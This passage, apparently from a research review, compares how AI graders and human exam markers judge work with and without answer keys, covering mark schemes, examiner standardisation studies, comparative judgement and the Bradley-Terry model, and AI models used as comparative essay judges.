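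The summarisation result comes from one judge and one collection of articles, though two repeat runs of the conditions with a reference gave nearly the same figures. It also covers only finding factual errors, a task for which a reference summary is a poor substitute for the article.

References did help in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, where graders chose the better of two whole responses. Differences from the reference may do less harm in such comparisons, because a difference that both responses share may count against both. The gain also depended on how graders were instructed to use the reference. Two existing methods raised average accuracy by only about 2 points, while the paper's own two raised it by 5 and 7 points. So a reference can help with open-ended work when the grader treats it as one example of good work.

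This is a problem for contrastive critique. A critic trained with reference summaries could learn to report every difference as an error, and would probably keep doing so without them. Pairing good answers with other good answers, as SCRIT did in mathematics, could help. For summaries or essays, this would require several good responses to each prompt, and someone would have to confirm that they were good. A rubric can avoid some of this work because one criterion can describe a property that many good answers share.

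### From mathematics and code to writing

The most direct test of transfer, which no study here quite performs, would be to train a critic on mathematics or code with an answer key, then have it grade essays or advice that people had also judged.

*CodeScaler* (2026) comes closest, and its result is positive. The researchers trained a general reward model further on code alone. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 73.6% to 76.9% on code, from 75.0% to 79.9% on mathematics and from 80.6% to 83.0% on conversation. They conclude that learning to judge code improves judgement more broadly. However, the conversation gain amounts to about three of the 129 questions, and those questions test for inserted errors, which a critic of code should be good at finding. The original model was also a general-purpose grader, so it could already judge conversation before the extra training.

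Other studies show that a model's skill at judging correctness poorly predicts its skill at judging taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models whose accuracy on a benchmark focused on correctness ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On everyday questions without a right answer, they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on correctness did almost equally well on the everyday questions. Part of the reason is that people themselves agree on such preferences only about 70% to 80% of the time, which limits how high a model can score.

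The results for writing are similar. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of writing and found almost no correlation (0.08) between their reasoning ability and accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was the best single grader *UQ* tested on hard questions with definite answers, but here it chose the preferred text 48.1% of the time in English and 42.0% in Chinese, no better than guessing. The study's explanation is that models without training on preferences rely on superficial cues.

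Training graders on writing itself seems to help more. In *LitBench* (2025), which uses stories from a Reddit writing forum, small reward models trained on writing preferences judged stories better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained for the task. Training graders to imitate another model's reasoning made them worse at judging stories. Methods such as SCRIT, which start by imitating written critiques, might have the same problem, though the reasoning in *LitBench* was about stories and did not come from comparisons with an answer key.

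Two other studies found weaknesses outside mathematics, but neither isolates the effect of training with a key. In *SLMJury* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 95.9% of answers in mathematics but only 58.7% in general reasoning. The researchers suspect that mathematics-heavy training caused the gap, but they did not control for other differences between models. The general reasoning questions also had right answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that both raw models had passed. The failure depended on the question, since every trained judge passed when asked which story was better.

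Experiments with models that write answers suggest that training on open-ended tasks may transfer to tasks with checkable answers more easily than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on mathematics with training on conversation, using either a reward model or a verifier that checks final answers. Training on conversation with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But the verifier produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever prompts the researchers used. If graders behave the same way, a developer who wants one grader for both kinds of work should start with human preferences about open-ended responses rather than an answer key for mathematics.

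## Human examiners: marking with and without model answers

Examination boards face a similar problem with human examiners. A large exam can need more than a hundred examiners, who must apply their training to scripts it didn't cover. Research on examiners is therefore a useful comparison for AI graders, although most of it measures how well examiners agree, and very little tests how they mark without an answer key.

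### How boards train examiners

The Principal Examiner, who sets the question paper, drafts the mark scheme and finalises it once students have sat the exam, as Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, explain. The board then trains the other examiners to apply it, a process known in England as standardisation. Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009), in *Thinking about making the right mark*, describe the usual steps for GCSEs, which students take at 16, and A-levels, which they take at 18:

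1. Each examiner marks a small practice batch.
2. The examiners meet. The Principal Examiner takes them through the mark scheme, and they mark some scripts under supervision and discuss them.
3. Each examiner marks a further sample, and a senior examiner checks it and gives personal feedback. An examiner whose marking is not reliable enough has to submit another sample before starting on the real scripts.

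Some boards now do this online. According to *Online standardisation*, examiners first practise on sample answers and can look up the agreed mark and the reasons for it. How they then mark a qualifying set determines whether they can start.

A mark scheme is a set of rules for awarding marks. It may include a model answer, which states what a right answer contains. An exemplar is a real piece of student work with an agreed mark.

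The mark scheme provides more of a model answer for some questions than for others. For short questions, a points-based scheme lists the points that earn credit. For a three-mark geography question on why Botswana had a higher death rate than the USA, the scheme listed eight acceptable ideas, such as diet, sanitation and health care, and any three earned full marks. For essays, a levels-based scheme describes several levels of quality, each with a range of marks, and the examiner chooses the level that fits best. The scheme may also list ideas a good essay could include, but an essay can earn high marks without them.

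Exemplars show what a level looks like in practice, and examiners use the standardisation meeting to settle how to read the mark scheme's wording. For *'Tools for the trade'*, Greatorex, Baird and Bell (2002) surveyed history examiners, one of whom wrote that the difference between "explanation" and "description" might become clear only in discussion. The 35 who replied rated the usefulness of each part of standardisation out of 7. The mark scheme and the meeting both averaged 6.25, exemplars 5.40 and discussion with other examiners 5.17.

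### Do exemplars and meetings improve marking?

The same three researchers also tested exemplars and meetings in two experiments, reported in *What makes marking reliable?*, a paper in the exam board AQA's research library. Everyone in both experiments had a mark scheme.

In the exemplar experiment, three groups of examiners marked a GCSE English paper. One group had only the mark scheme. The other two also received exemplars with the Principal Examiner's marks and reasons. One of these groups had exemplars from the middle of each level's mark range, and the other had exemplars from the bottom.

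The researchers measured accuracy by how far an examiner's mark was from the Principal Examiner's, in either direction. The three groups did not differ significantly, though according to Meadows and Billington, the group without exemplars was the most accurate.

Examiners with mid-level exemplars marked more harshly than the others, possibly because they took a typical script for a borderline one. If a level covers 10 to 14 marks and the exemplar is worth 12, an examiner who treats the exemplar as the minimum for that level will push scripts worth 10 or 11 down to the level below. AI graders can make a similar mistake by treating one good summary as the standard that every other summary has to match.

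In the meeting experiment, 45 GCSE History examiners received exemplars and marked a first batch of scripts. One group then attended a meeting at which the Principal Examiner decided how to interpret the scheme, another attended a meeting that reached decisions by consensus, and a third had no meeting. When they marked a second batch, the groups did not differ significantly in how well their marks agreed.

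Every group had a mark scheme, so these null results show at most that exemplars and meetings add little for experienced examiners who already have a scheme. They do not show whether the scheme kept the marks consistent, or whether examiners could have managed without it. The history examiners had marked another paper from the same exam in summer 2001, and Greatorex and colleagues suggest that this shared experience may have helped. Distinguishing the effect of the scheme from that of shared experience would have required a group without a scheme. Differences that were not statistically significant may also be real but small.

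There may have been little room for improvement in any case. AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for the exam regulator Ofqual, warns that many such experiments recruit people who already mark well. Suto and colleagues trained four groups of experienced biology examiners, 29 people in all, using different pairs of methods, including a meeting, personal feedback and written feedback prepared in advance. Before training, the examiners gave exactly the reference mark 74% of the time. Afterwards, the groups did so 77% to 80% of the time, and no pair of methods was significantly better than another.

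Other research supports working together. Meadows and Billington describe a study by Breland and Jones in which the reliability of essay marks was 0.75 when examiners worked in the same place and 0.62 when they worked at home. But the examiners at home also had no team leader checking their marking, so working together may not explain the difference.

### Psychology examiners and questions outside their training

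The closest human test of transfer comes from Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2009), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* They trained examiners on one set of psychology questions and measured whether their marking of another set also improved.

The study recruited 24 examiners. Twelve had marked other A-level psychology exams, and twelve were new recruits who had not yet marked any. Half of each group attended a standardisation meeting, and the others did all their training remotely.

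The questions came in closely matched pairs. The short-answer questions were from two sections of the same exam, one on cognitive psychology and the other on social psychology. Each section had four questions worth 2 marks each and one worth 4. The essays were question 4 from two consecutive years, each with two parts worth 12 marks. Examiners trained only on the cognitive psychology section and one year's essays, but they had mark schemes for everything from the start.

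Each examiner first marked 600 answers, half from each set. For the training, they marked five answers to each question, then opened a sealed envelope containing a Team Leader's marks and explanations and compared these with their own. They did the same with five more, which the meeting groups discussed in person. After marking another ten, they each had a phone call with the Team Leader. Finally, they marked 600 new answers, which the researchers had matched to the first 600 by their original exam marks.

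The table shows the average gap between an examiner's mark and the Team Leader's. The figures for after training follow from the published statistics.

| Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-mark, in training | 0.30 | 0.27 | −9% |
| 2-mark, not in training | 0.41 | 0.33 | −18% |
| 4-mark, in training | 0.52 | 0.73 | +40% |
| 4-mark, not in training | 1.04 | 1.03 | −1% |
| Essays, in training | 2.14 | 1.60 | −25% |
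| Essays, not in training | 2.04 | 1.43 | −30% |

Training made examiners about half a mark more accurate on the 12-mark essays, whether or not they had trained on the question. On the 2-mark questions, they improved by less than a tenth of a mark. Training on the 4-mark question made their marking of it worse, and the study does not establish why. Their marking of the matching question hardly changed, so the problem was probably specific to the question they trained on.

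Raikes and colleagues conclude that the examiners learned something they could apply elsewhere. This is plausible, but marking improved at least as much on the essays and 2-mark questions outside the training as on those in it. If training had taught examiners anything specific to its own questions, their marking of those questions would probably have improved more. Something other than training may have contributed to the improvement.

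Practice is an obvious possible explanation, since the examiners had already marked 600 answers before their training began, and no untrained group marked both batches. Training can have an effect beyond practice, at least in language exams. Suto and colleagues describe an experiment by Shohamy and colleagues that compared trained and untrained markers of writing in English as a foreign language. Both groups marked reliably, but intensive training improved agreement.

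Examiners may also have learned how strict each Team Leader was. One Team Leader set the reference marks for both sets of short answers, and another set them for both years' essays. An examiner who learned in training that the essay leader was generous could have raised every essay mark and come closer to the reference on both questions. The examiner would then be transferring one person's standard, which would not help when working for a different leader. Reference marks from a second leader would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the first leader's standard.

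Experience made little difference. The next table shows the average gap after training, adjusted for accuracy beforehand, where the paper reports all four groups.

| Questions | Experienced, meeting | Experienced, remote | New, meeting | New, remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-mark, in training | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 2-mark, not in training | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4-mark, in training | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
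| Essays, in training | 1.46 | 1.59 | 1.81 | 1.51 |

Experienced examiners were significantly more accurate than new ones only on the 4-mark question in the training. On questions not covered in the training, the two groups were about equally accurate. Examiners who trained at the meeting did slightly better on the 2-mark questions in the training, but those who trained remotely did better on the essays not covered in it, with an average gap of 1.35 marks compared with 1.51 for the meeting group.

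These group differences are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The tests treat thousands of marks as separate observations, although the marks came from only 23 examiners, judging by the published totals. Raikes and colleagues report no significance test for the improvement from before to after training, the result that matters most for transfer.

Even if training caused the whole improvement, the examiners only had to apply what they learned to similar questions. The new questions had the same format and marks as the old ones, and the essays were factual, with a prescriptive mark scheme. The examiners also had a mark scheme for every new question, whereas SCRIT's critic had to work without its key. The psychology experiment is closer to training an AI grader with mark schemes and then giving it a new scheme for each new question.

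Evidence that human examiners' skills carry over more widely is also limited to questions with mark schemes. In *Who should mark our science exams?*, Pointer found that GCSE science examiners seemed equally well suited to marking biology, chemistry and physics. Suto and colleagues found that experienced maths and physics examiners were fairly accurate before any training, although about half the questions were new to them. They suggest that examiners' skills may transfer within a subject more than exam boards assume.

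### Agreement on short answers and essays

If examiners depend on their answer key, they should agree less as the key becomes less definite. Bramley (2009) examined this in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, using 1,012 questions from 38 public exams. He counted how often examiners' marks were identical to those of the team leaders who checked them. Some questions were objective, meaning the mark scheme gave the only acceptable answer. Others had points-based or levels-based schemes.

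| Marks available | Objective | Points-based | Points-based, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | – | 85.0% | 81.5% |

Examiners agreed more on objective questions than on points-based ones at every question size. They also agreed more when a question had exactly as many acceptable points as marks. The Botswana question had more acceptable points than marks, so its examiners had a longer list to compare each answer with. This fits the idea that questions with many acceptable answers are harder to mark.

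But agreement also falls because there are more marks to agree on. If an examiner and a team leader agree on each mark with probability p, independently of the others, they agree exactly on a question worth n marks with probability pⁿ. The last column of the table applies this formula to points-based questions, with p = 0.967. The formula predicts slightly less agreement than Bramley observed, so the number of marks is enough to explain the whole decline. On a 20-mark question, it gives exact agreement only 51% of the time, even though the examiner would be no worse at judging each point.

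Essays are difficult to compare with short answers because they are worth more marks, take more writing and usually have levels-based schemes, so a simple average would mix the effects of all three. When Bramley compared questions worth similar marks, examiners agreed slightly more under points-based schemes on 4-mark questions and equally well under both kinds on questions worth 5 to 9 marks. On questions worth 10 or more, they agreed more under levels-based schemes. He warns that the high-mark essay questions came mostly from a few subjects, which could explain the reversal.

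The way boards check marking may also have made essay marking look more consistent than it was. Team leaders could see the first examiner's mark, and Bramley suggests that they may have let it stand on an essay unless they seriously disagreed. Meadows and Billington describe a study by Murphy in which re-marking correlations were about 0.95 when earlier marks and comments were visible and about 0.85 when they were not. AlphaPlus reports that in a later study by Black, Suto and Bramley, where examiners did not see the reference marks, they were consistently more accurate with points-based mark schemes than with levels-based ones.

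Exact agreement is a harsh measure for essays, because being one mark out counts the same as being ten out. In the psychology experiment, the average gap after training was 12% to 13% of the available marks on essays and 14% to 17% on the 2-mark questions. By that measure, examiners marked the essays slightly more accurately, although these essays were unusually factual. Errors on different parts of an essay can also cancel out, which is much less likely on a 2-mark question.

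Black and colleagues also found that examiners marked unusual answers less accurately than typical ones. A list of expected answers helps least with answers that its writer did not foresee. AlphaPlus notes that some researchers therefore recommend stating the principle for awarding marks instead of trying to list every possible answer.

A board can always raise agreement between markers by accepting fewer answers, but that can make the exam worse. Bramley imagines a question that asks for two types of rock, with igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic all acceptable. Asking for two types other than igneous would leave only two right answers and should make marking more consistent, but it would be unfair to a student who knew two types, one of them igneous.

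### Marking without a mark scheme

There is little evidence on how examiners mark without model answers. Most studies that withhold something from essay examiners withhold the marking criteria, which seldom include a model answer. These studies mainly measure how much examiners agree, not whether their marks are right.

In a 1939 study by Cast, which Meadows and Billington describe, twelve examiners marked the same forty English essays by four methods, with eight weeks between rounds. Giving separate marks for the main aspects of good writing was the most reliable method, but marking by general impression was a close second.

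Follman and Anderson (1967) had five groups of five examiners mark ten essays. Four groups used published rating scales or checklists, and the fifth used whatever criteria its members liked. Consistency within every group was at least 0.81, and the group with no set criteria reached 0.95. However, almost all the examiners were studying to teach English, so they probably had similar ideas about good writing. Follman and Anderson suggested that a rating system would help most when examiners had more varied backgrounds.

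Wood and Quinn had ten examiners mark 100 English scripts by general impression before briefing them on the board's detailed method. They concluded that switching between the two methods would affect a student's result no more than switching examiners. This could mean that impression marking was good, or that examiners already disagreed so much that the change of method hardly mattered.

Meadows and Billington report Wiliam's account of an English GCSE assessed entirely by coursework, for which teachers learned to agree on grades without specific criteria. The teachers did not necessarily agree on which qualities had earned a piece of work its grade.

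AlphaPlus describes an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn that tested whether criteria direct markers' attention to the right things. People marked two essays, once with a scheme and once without. One essay was well written but did not answer the question, and the other answered it but contained spelling and grammar mistakes. The scheme put relevance ahead of technical accuracy, yet education students preferred the well-written essay with or without it. Business and marketing students preferred the relevant essay without the scheme and rated the two about equally with it. None of the markers had been trained to use the scheme, so the result mainly shows that giving people criteria does not ensure that they apply them.

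The closest evidence on model answers comes from Pinot de Moira's study of levels-based mark schemes, which AlphaPlus also describes. Examiners marked slightly more accurately when the schemes did not list possible content within their levels, but the difference was not significant. Every examiner still had descriptions of the levels, so the study does not show how well they would have marked with no guidance. It also does not apply to questions with one right answer, where examiners might depend much more on a model answer.

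### What examiners know before training

Examiners start from a different position than AI graders because boards mostly recruit people who have taught the subject, and they often mark well before standardisation. In a separate experiment, Suto and colleagues compared experienced GCSE examiners with graduates who had a relevant degree but had never taught or marked, with six of each in maths and six of each in physics. The table shows how often they gave exactly the Principal Examiner's mark before and after a five- to six-hour meeting.

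| Examiners | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, experienced | 90% | 89% |
| Maths, graduates | 84% | 88% |
| Physics, experienced | 83% | 85% |
| Physics, graduates | 76% | 84% |

The meeting brought the graduates almost level with the experienced examiners. Most of their improvement came on questions that needed more than a simple check against the mark scheme, where the physics graduates rose from 67% to 77%. There was no untrained group, so some of this improvement may again be due to practice. The graduates were already fairly accurate when they started, mostly because of their degrees and the mark scheme.

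Formal expertise matters less for some exams. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* compared 97 GCSE English examiners with 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other disciplines. Overall, the four groups marked equally accurately, although the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) gave 57 people with different backgrounds the usual training and found that marking most questions did not require teaching experience. Markers without it were slightly less reliable on the Shakespeare reading and writing tasks.

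The people in these studies could probably have answered most of the questions they marked. Undergraduates who have never studied English at university can still read a passage and write about it, and a physics graduate can answer GCSE physics questions. Without a key, GPT-4o also graded fairly well on questions it could answer, but much worse on the others. Wood and Quinn's examiners lost little by marking on impression, but they were marking schoolwork in a subject they knew. They might have lost much more on questions they could not have answered themselves.

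## Comparative judgement: grading open-ended work with no mark scheme

In comparative judgement, a judge looks at two pieces of work and chooses the better one, often with no more guidance than the question "Which is the better writing?" Several judges make many such choices, and a statistical model converts them into a score for each piece. Unlike an examiner who marks by general impression, the judges don't have to turn their impressions into numbers.

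Comparative judgement is based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 argument that people are more consistent at comparing two things than at judging one alone. For example, people give widely varying estimates of how heavy an object is, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier (Jones and Davies, 2023, *Comparative judgement in education research*).

In the 1990s, researchers used the method to check whether exams from different years or boards were equally hard, with examiners comparing paper scripts. Online software later made it practical for grading students' work. No More Marking, a British company whose website several of the studies below used, says more than 1,400 schools around the world use comparative judgement.

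### From choices to a scale

Most studies use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If two pieces of work have scores a and b, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b)).

Two pieces with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A piece that is 1 unit ahead has a chance of 2.72/3.72, or 73%. A lead of 2 units gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

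The software calculates the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. Suppose judges prefer essay A to essay B in 73 comparisons out of 100, and B to essay C in 73 out of 100. The model puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C. It then predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, although no judge has compared the two.

These indirect links keep the work manageable. A hundred essays can form 4,950 pairs, but a common guideline is to collect ten times as many comparisons as essays, or 1,000 in this case. Each comparison involves two essays, so each essay appears in about 20 of them.

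The model also accounts for the strength of the competing essays, so an essay that wins half its comparisons against strong essays gets a higher score than one that wins half against weak essays. A judge's harshness or leniency does not in itself affect the scores, because every comparison has one winner and one loser.

### How many comparisons a reliable scale needs

Researchers usually report scale separation reliability, which is

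(observed variance − mean squared error) / observed variance.

The observed variance measures how widely the scores are spread, and the mean squared error measures how uncertain they are. If the variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8)/4 = 0.80, so about 80% of the variance reflects differences between the pieces and the rest is noise.

The uncertainty in a piece's score shrinks with each comparison. If the piece has a probability p of winning, the comparison adds p(1 − p) to the total information, and the squared error is 1 divided by that total. Evenly matched pairs add the most, 0.25 each, so five of them reduce the squared error to 0.8. A pair where one piece has a 91% chance of winning adds only 0.08. Randomly chosen pairs are often this uneven, so real exercises need more than five comparisons per piece.

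*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

Some published reliabilities are too high. Adaptive software saves effort by pairing pieces whose scores already look close, but this can inflate the reliability. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, compared two exercises on the same essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing, yet the adaptive scores were slightly worse at predicting the students' other results in English.

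Jones and Davies prefer to check reliability more directly, by dividing the judges into two random groups, building a scale from each group's choices and correlating the two scales. They repeat this many times and take the median correlation. They have sometimes found a scale separation reliability above 0.7 when the split-half figure was below 0.7.

### Students as judges of mathematics

Comparative judgement needs judges who can recognise good work, but they don't have to be examiners. In *Peer assessment of mathematical understanding using comparative judgement*, Jones and Sirl (2017) had first-year university students judge each other's answers to an open-ended calculus question. The students had no mark scheme or model answer and were told only to choose the answer that showed the better understanding.

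The 132 students made 3,258 comparisons, or about 47 per answer. The split-half reliability was 0.80. The scale separation reliability was 0.89, though the software chose the pairs adaptively. The scores had an average correlation of 0.26 with the course's seven other assessments, close to the average correlation of 0.31 among those assessments.

The lecturer and a doctoral student also judged 50 pairs each, and their choices fitted the students' scale. Jones and Sirl also describe an earlier experiment by Jones and Alcock, which provides a stronger check because experts and 193 students judged the same calculus answers. The students' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.77.

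After the exercise, one student commented that when both answers in a pair were wrong, it was sometimes impossible to decide which was better. Another had mostly compared the answers with their own, because nobody had told them the right one. Chen and colleagues assume that an AI grader without a key also compares answers with its own.

If many students judged this way, those who had done badly on the test should have been worse judges. Jones and Sirl found only a slight tendency for weaker students to disagree with the other judges, and it was not statistically significant. But the study measured agreement with the group, and a student who shared a common misconception would have agreed with many others.

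### Comparing, ranking and marking the same history answers

Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Rank ordering versus marking*, tested the method for Ofqual. They used AS-level history, an exam that students usually take at 17, and chose one question on historical sources from each of three exam boards. For each question, a team of 12 to 15 examiners judged 60 answers in two ways:

- **Paired comparison.** Each examiner chose the better of two answers 60 times.
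- **Rank ordering.** Each examiner put all 60 answers in order, slotting them between six or seven example answers that the Principal Examiner had already ranked.

Ordinary marks for the same answers came from another study, in which six to eight examiners had used the mark scheme.

The examiners who compared and ranked answers had no mark scheme, but the Principal Examiners had drawn a diagram of the qualities that make a good answer and spent a day training their teams to apply it using the example answers. The study therefore tests judging with looser guidance rather than with none.

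The paired comparisons had a reliability of 0.87 to 0.88, and the resulting order had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.86 with the order from the average marks. Individual examiners agreed with their Principal Examiner about equally well when they ranked (0.59) and when they marked (0.57). Holmes and colleagues also checked how well each method's order matched the students' results on a second history paper:

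| Correlation with the second paper | AQA | OCR | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Rank ordering | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Paired comparison | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

No method was consistently better. Working without a mark scheme caused little or no loss of accuracy, at least for professional history markers.

Time is harder to compare. The full set of comparisons for the Pearson question took examiners about 60 hours in total, while one examiner ranked the answers in about 15 hours. Holmes and colleagues then simulated smaller exercises by discarding comparisons at random. About 155 comparisons predicted the second paper as well as two markers did, and would have taken 12.5 minutes per answer instead of 30.

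No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* cites this study as showing that comparison is as accurate as double marking and takes half the time. The evidence for this claim is weak. Holmes and colleagues did not time the marking but assumed it took about as long as ranking. In their simulations, the statistical model also began to break down below about 150 comparisons, so an exam board that planned for 155 would have almost no margin.

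### Quick marks against comparisons

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, did time the judges. Fifteen experienced markers graded GCSE English essays by three methods, with a different set of 150 essays for each method. They compared essays in pairs, ranked them in packs of ten, and tried a new method called levels-only marking, which uses a short mark scheme. The marker chooses one level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, without deciding where within each level the essay belongs.

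The table compares these methods with ordinary marking by one examiner. Predictive value is the correlation with the student's mark for a similar essay in another exam. For rank ordering, the number of judgements is the number of packs each essay appeared in.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | Not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
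| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Rank ordering | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Paired comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Paired comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Paired comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With enough comparisons, comparative judgement predicted the other essay mark significantly better than ordinary marking did, but it took almost four times as long. Three levels-only marks per essay predicted it nearly as well and took about as long as one ordinary mark.

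The three new methods did not differ significantly from each other in predictive value, and ordinary marks were also slightly less predictive for the essays in the ranking set. The reliability figures come from different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable. The hours also exclude time spent writing the mark scheme and training people to use it, where comparison should save the most time.

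### A quick form of multiple marking?

Levels-only marking involves no comparison between essays, yet it did well once three people had marked each one. This fits Benton and Gallacher's argument that comparative judgement works because many judges see each piece and a statistical model combines their views, not because judges compare essays side by side.

Benton and Gallacher tested this on 150 GCSE English essays. Sixteen judges had compared random pairs, giving each essay about 13 comparisons, and 17 other examiners had marked all 150 essays with a mark scheme. Benton and Gallacher replaced every real comparison with an artificial one. For example, if a judge had compared essays 131 and 20, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given those two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then fitted the same kind of model to the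 artificial choices. The table shows how well each set of scores predicted the students' English coursework and English literature results.

| Source of the scores | Coursework | Literature |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner's marks | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two examiners' marks | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Real comparisons | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial comparisons made from marks | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 examiners' marks | 0.66 | 0.74 |

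The artificial comparisons did as well as the real ones, even though they were produced without any examiner comparing work. Part of the advantage over a single examiner also came from the statistics. When Benton and Gallacher adjusted each examiner's marks for harshness and spread, the predictive value of a single mark rose to 0.51 for coursework and 0.58 for literature.

The real comparisons took an estimated 23.5 minutes per essay, slightly longer than marking each essay three times, but the scores were about as good as those from marking each essay twice.

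The best evidence against this explanation comes from a study in which pupils, not examiners, did the judging. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon (2015) randomly assigned 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 to two groups. Both groups judged the same 24 answers to a question about fractions, with "understanding of fractions" as the only criterion. One group chose the better answer from each pair, and the other rated answers one at a time from 0 to 100.

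| | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between schools | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Correlation with experts | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Having many judges cannot explain this difference, because more than 20 pupils in each school rated each answer. Averaging their ratings should largely have cancelled out harsh and lenient raters, yet the averages from different schools were unrelated. Such a complete failure is surprising, and the 0-to-100 slider may have contributed to it.

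The failure seems specific to the pupils, because an expert's ratings of the same answers had a correlation of 0.70 with other experts' comparisons. The question asked for a list of fractions in order of size, and each pupil also had part of an answer key, a strip of paper with the correct order. The pupils did not judge mainly by whether the order was correct, since this was only moderately related to the scores from comparison.

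These two studies are compatible because experienced examiners already have a standard in mind and can apply it to one essay at a time, so a second essay adds little. Pupils have no such standard, and a second answer gives them something to judge the first one by. Benton and Gallacher's artificial comparisons came from marks that examiners had awarded with a mark scheme, so they don't show that marks awarded without one would have done as well. The real comparisons are an imperfect test of this too, because the judges had marked the same exam question before.

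Comparing essays can even make trained examiners' marking less reliable. In *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019) gave ten history examiners the usual training, which taught them to apply the mark scheme, and a new training, which taught them to rank essays before giving them marks. The examiners marked 50 essays after each. Their marks were significantly more reliable after the usual training, although ranking was slightly better for the very best and very worst essays.

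### Long essays of similar quality

Comparative judgement works best when the pieces differ clearly in quality. In the earlier example, real differences accounted for 3.2 of the observed variance of 4, and error for the other 0.8. If the pieces were half as spread out in quality, real differences would contribute only 0.8, and the same error would reduce reliability to 0.50. Restoring reliability to 0.80 would take about four times as many comparisons.

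Thwaites, Kollias and Paquot (2024), in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, tested the method on essays of this harder kind. The writers were English learners of fairly similar skill, and their essays averaged about 600 words, more than twice the length in most earlier studies. The judges came mainly from applied linguistics. One experiment used 48 essays on a single topic, and the other 50 essays on five topics.

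| | One topic | Five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per essay to reach 0.80 | 25 | 20 |
| Final reliability | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with rubric grades | 0.67 | 0.68 |

An earlier study of shorter essays with a wider range of quality reached a reliability of about 0.90 after only 11 comparisons per essay, and its scores correlated above 0.90 with rubric grades. Thwaites and colleagues expected the mix of topics to cause problems, but it made no difference. They think the narrow range of quality is the most likely reason for the weaker results, although they could not separate its effect from that of length.

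Some essays also got very different results from the two methods. Judges ranked one essay fourth from the top of its set, but the rubric put it in the second-lowest of the four levels represented. Either result could be wrong, since rubric grades contain errors too.

### AI models as comparative judges

Language models seem more like the pupils than the examiners, because they grade essays better by comparing them than by giving marks. Kim and Jo (2024) found this for GPT-4 in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*. In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, No More Marking reports a similar result from its own trials, in which models that had to assign marks made strange errors and often disagreed with people.

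*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) turns comparative judgement into a full grading method. A model reads the essay question, a scoring rubric and two student essays, explains its reasoning and picks the better essay. It judges every pair twice, swapping their order, because models can favour an essay for its position. A second model then learns a score for each essay from these choices. *LCES* drops marks but keeps the rubric, so it does not show how well a model compares essays without one.

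It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from comparing essays and how much comes from having many judgements of each essay instead of a single mark. Benton and Gallacher's test would separate the two effects. Researchers could have a model mark each essay many times, convert the marks into artificial comparisons, and see whether real comparisons still did better.

Schools already use AI judges on a large scale. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports a trial by No More Marking with 5,251 first-year pupils at 44 secondary schools. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 decisions by human judges. In the company's previous assessment of that year group, human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company had used its mix of human and AI judges on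 nearly half a million pieces of writing.

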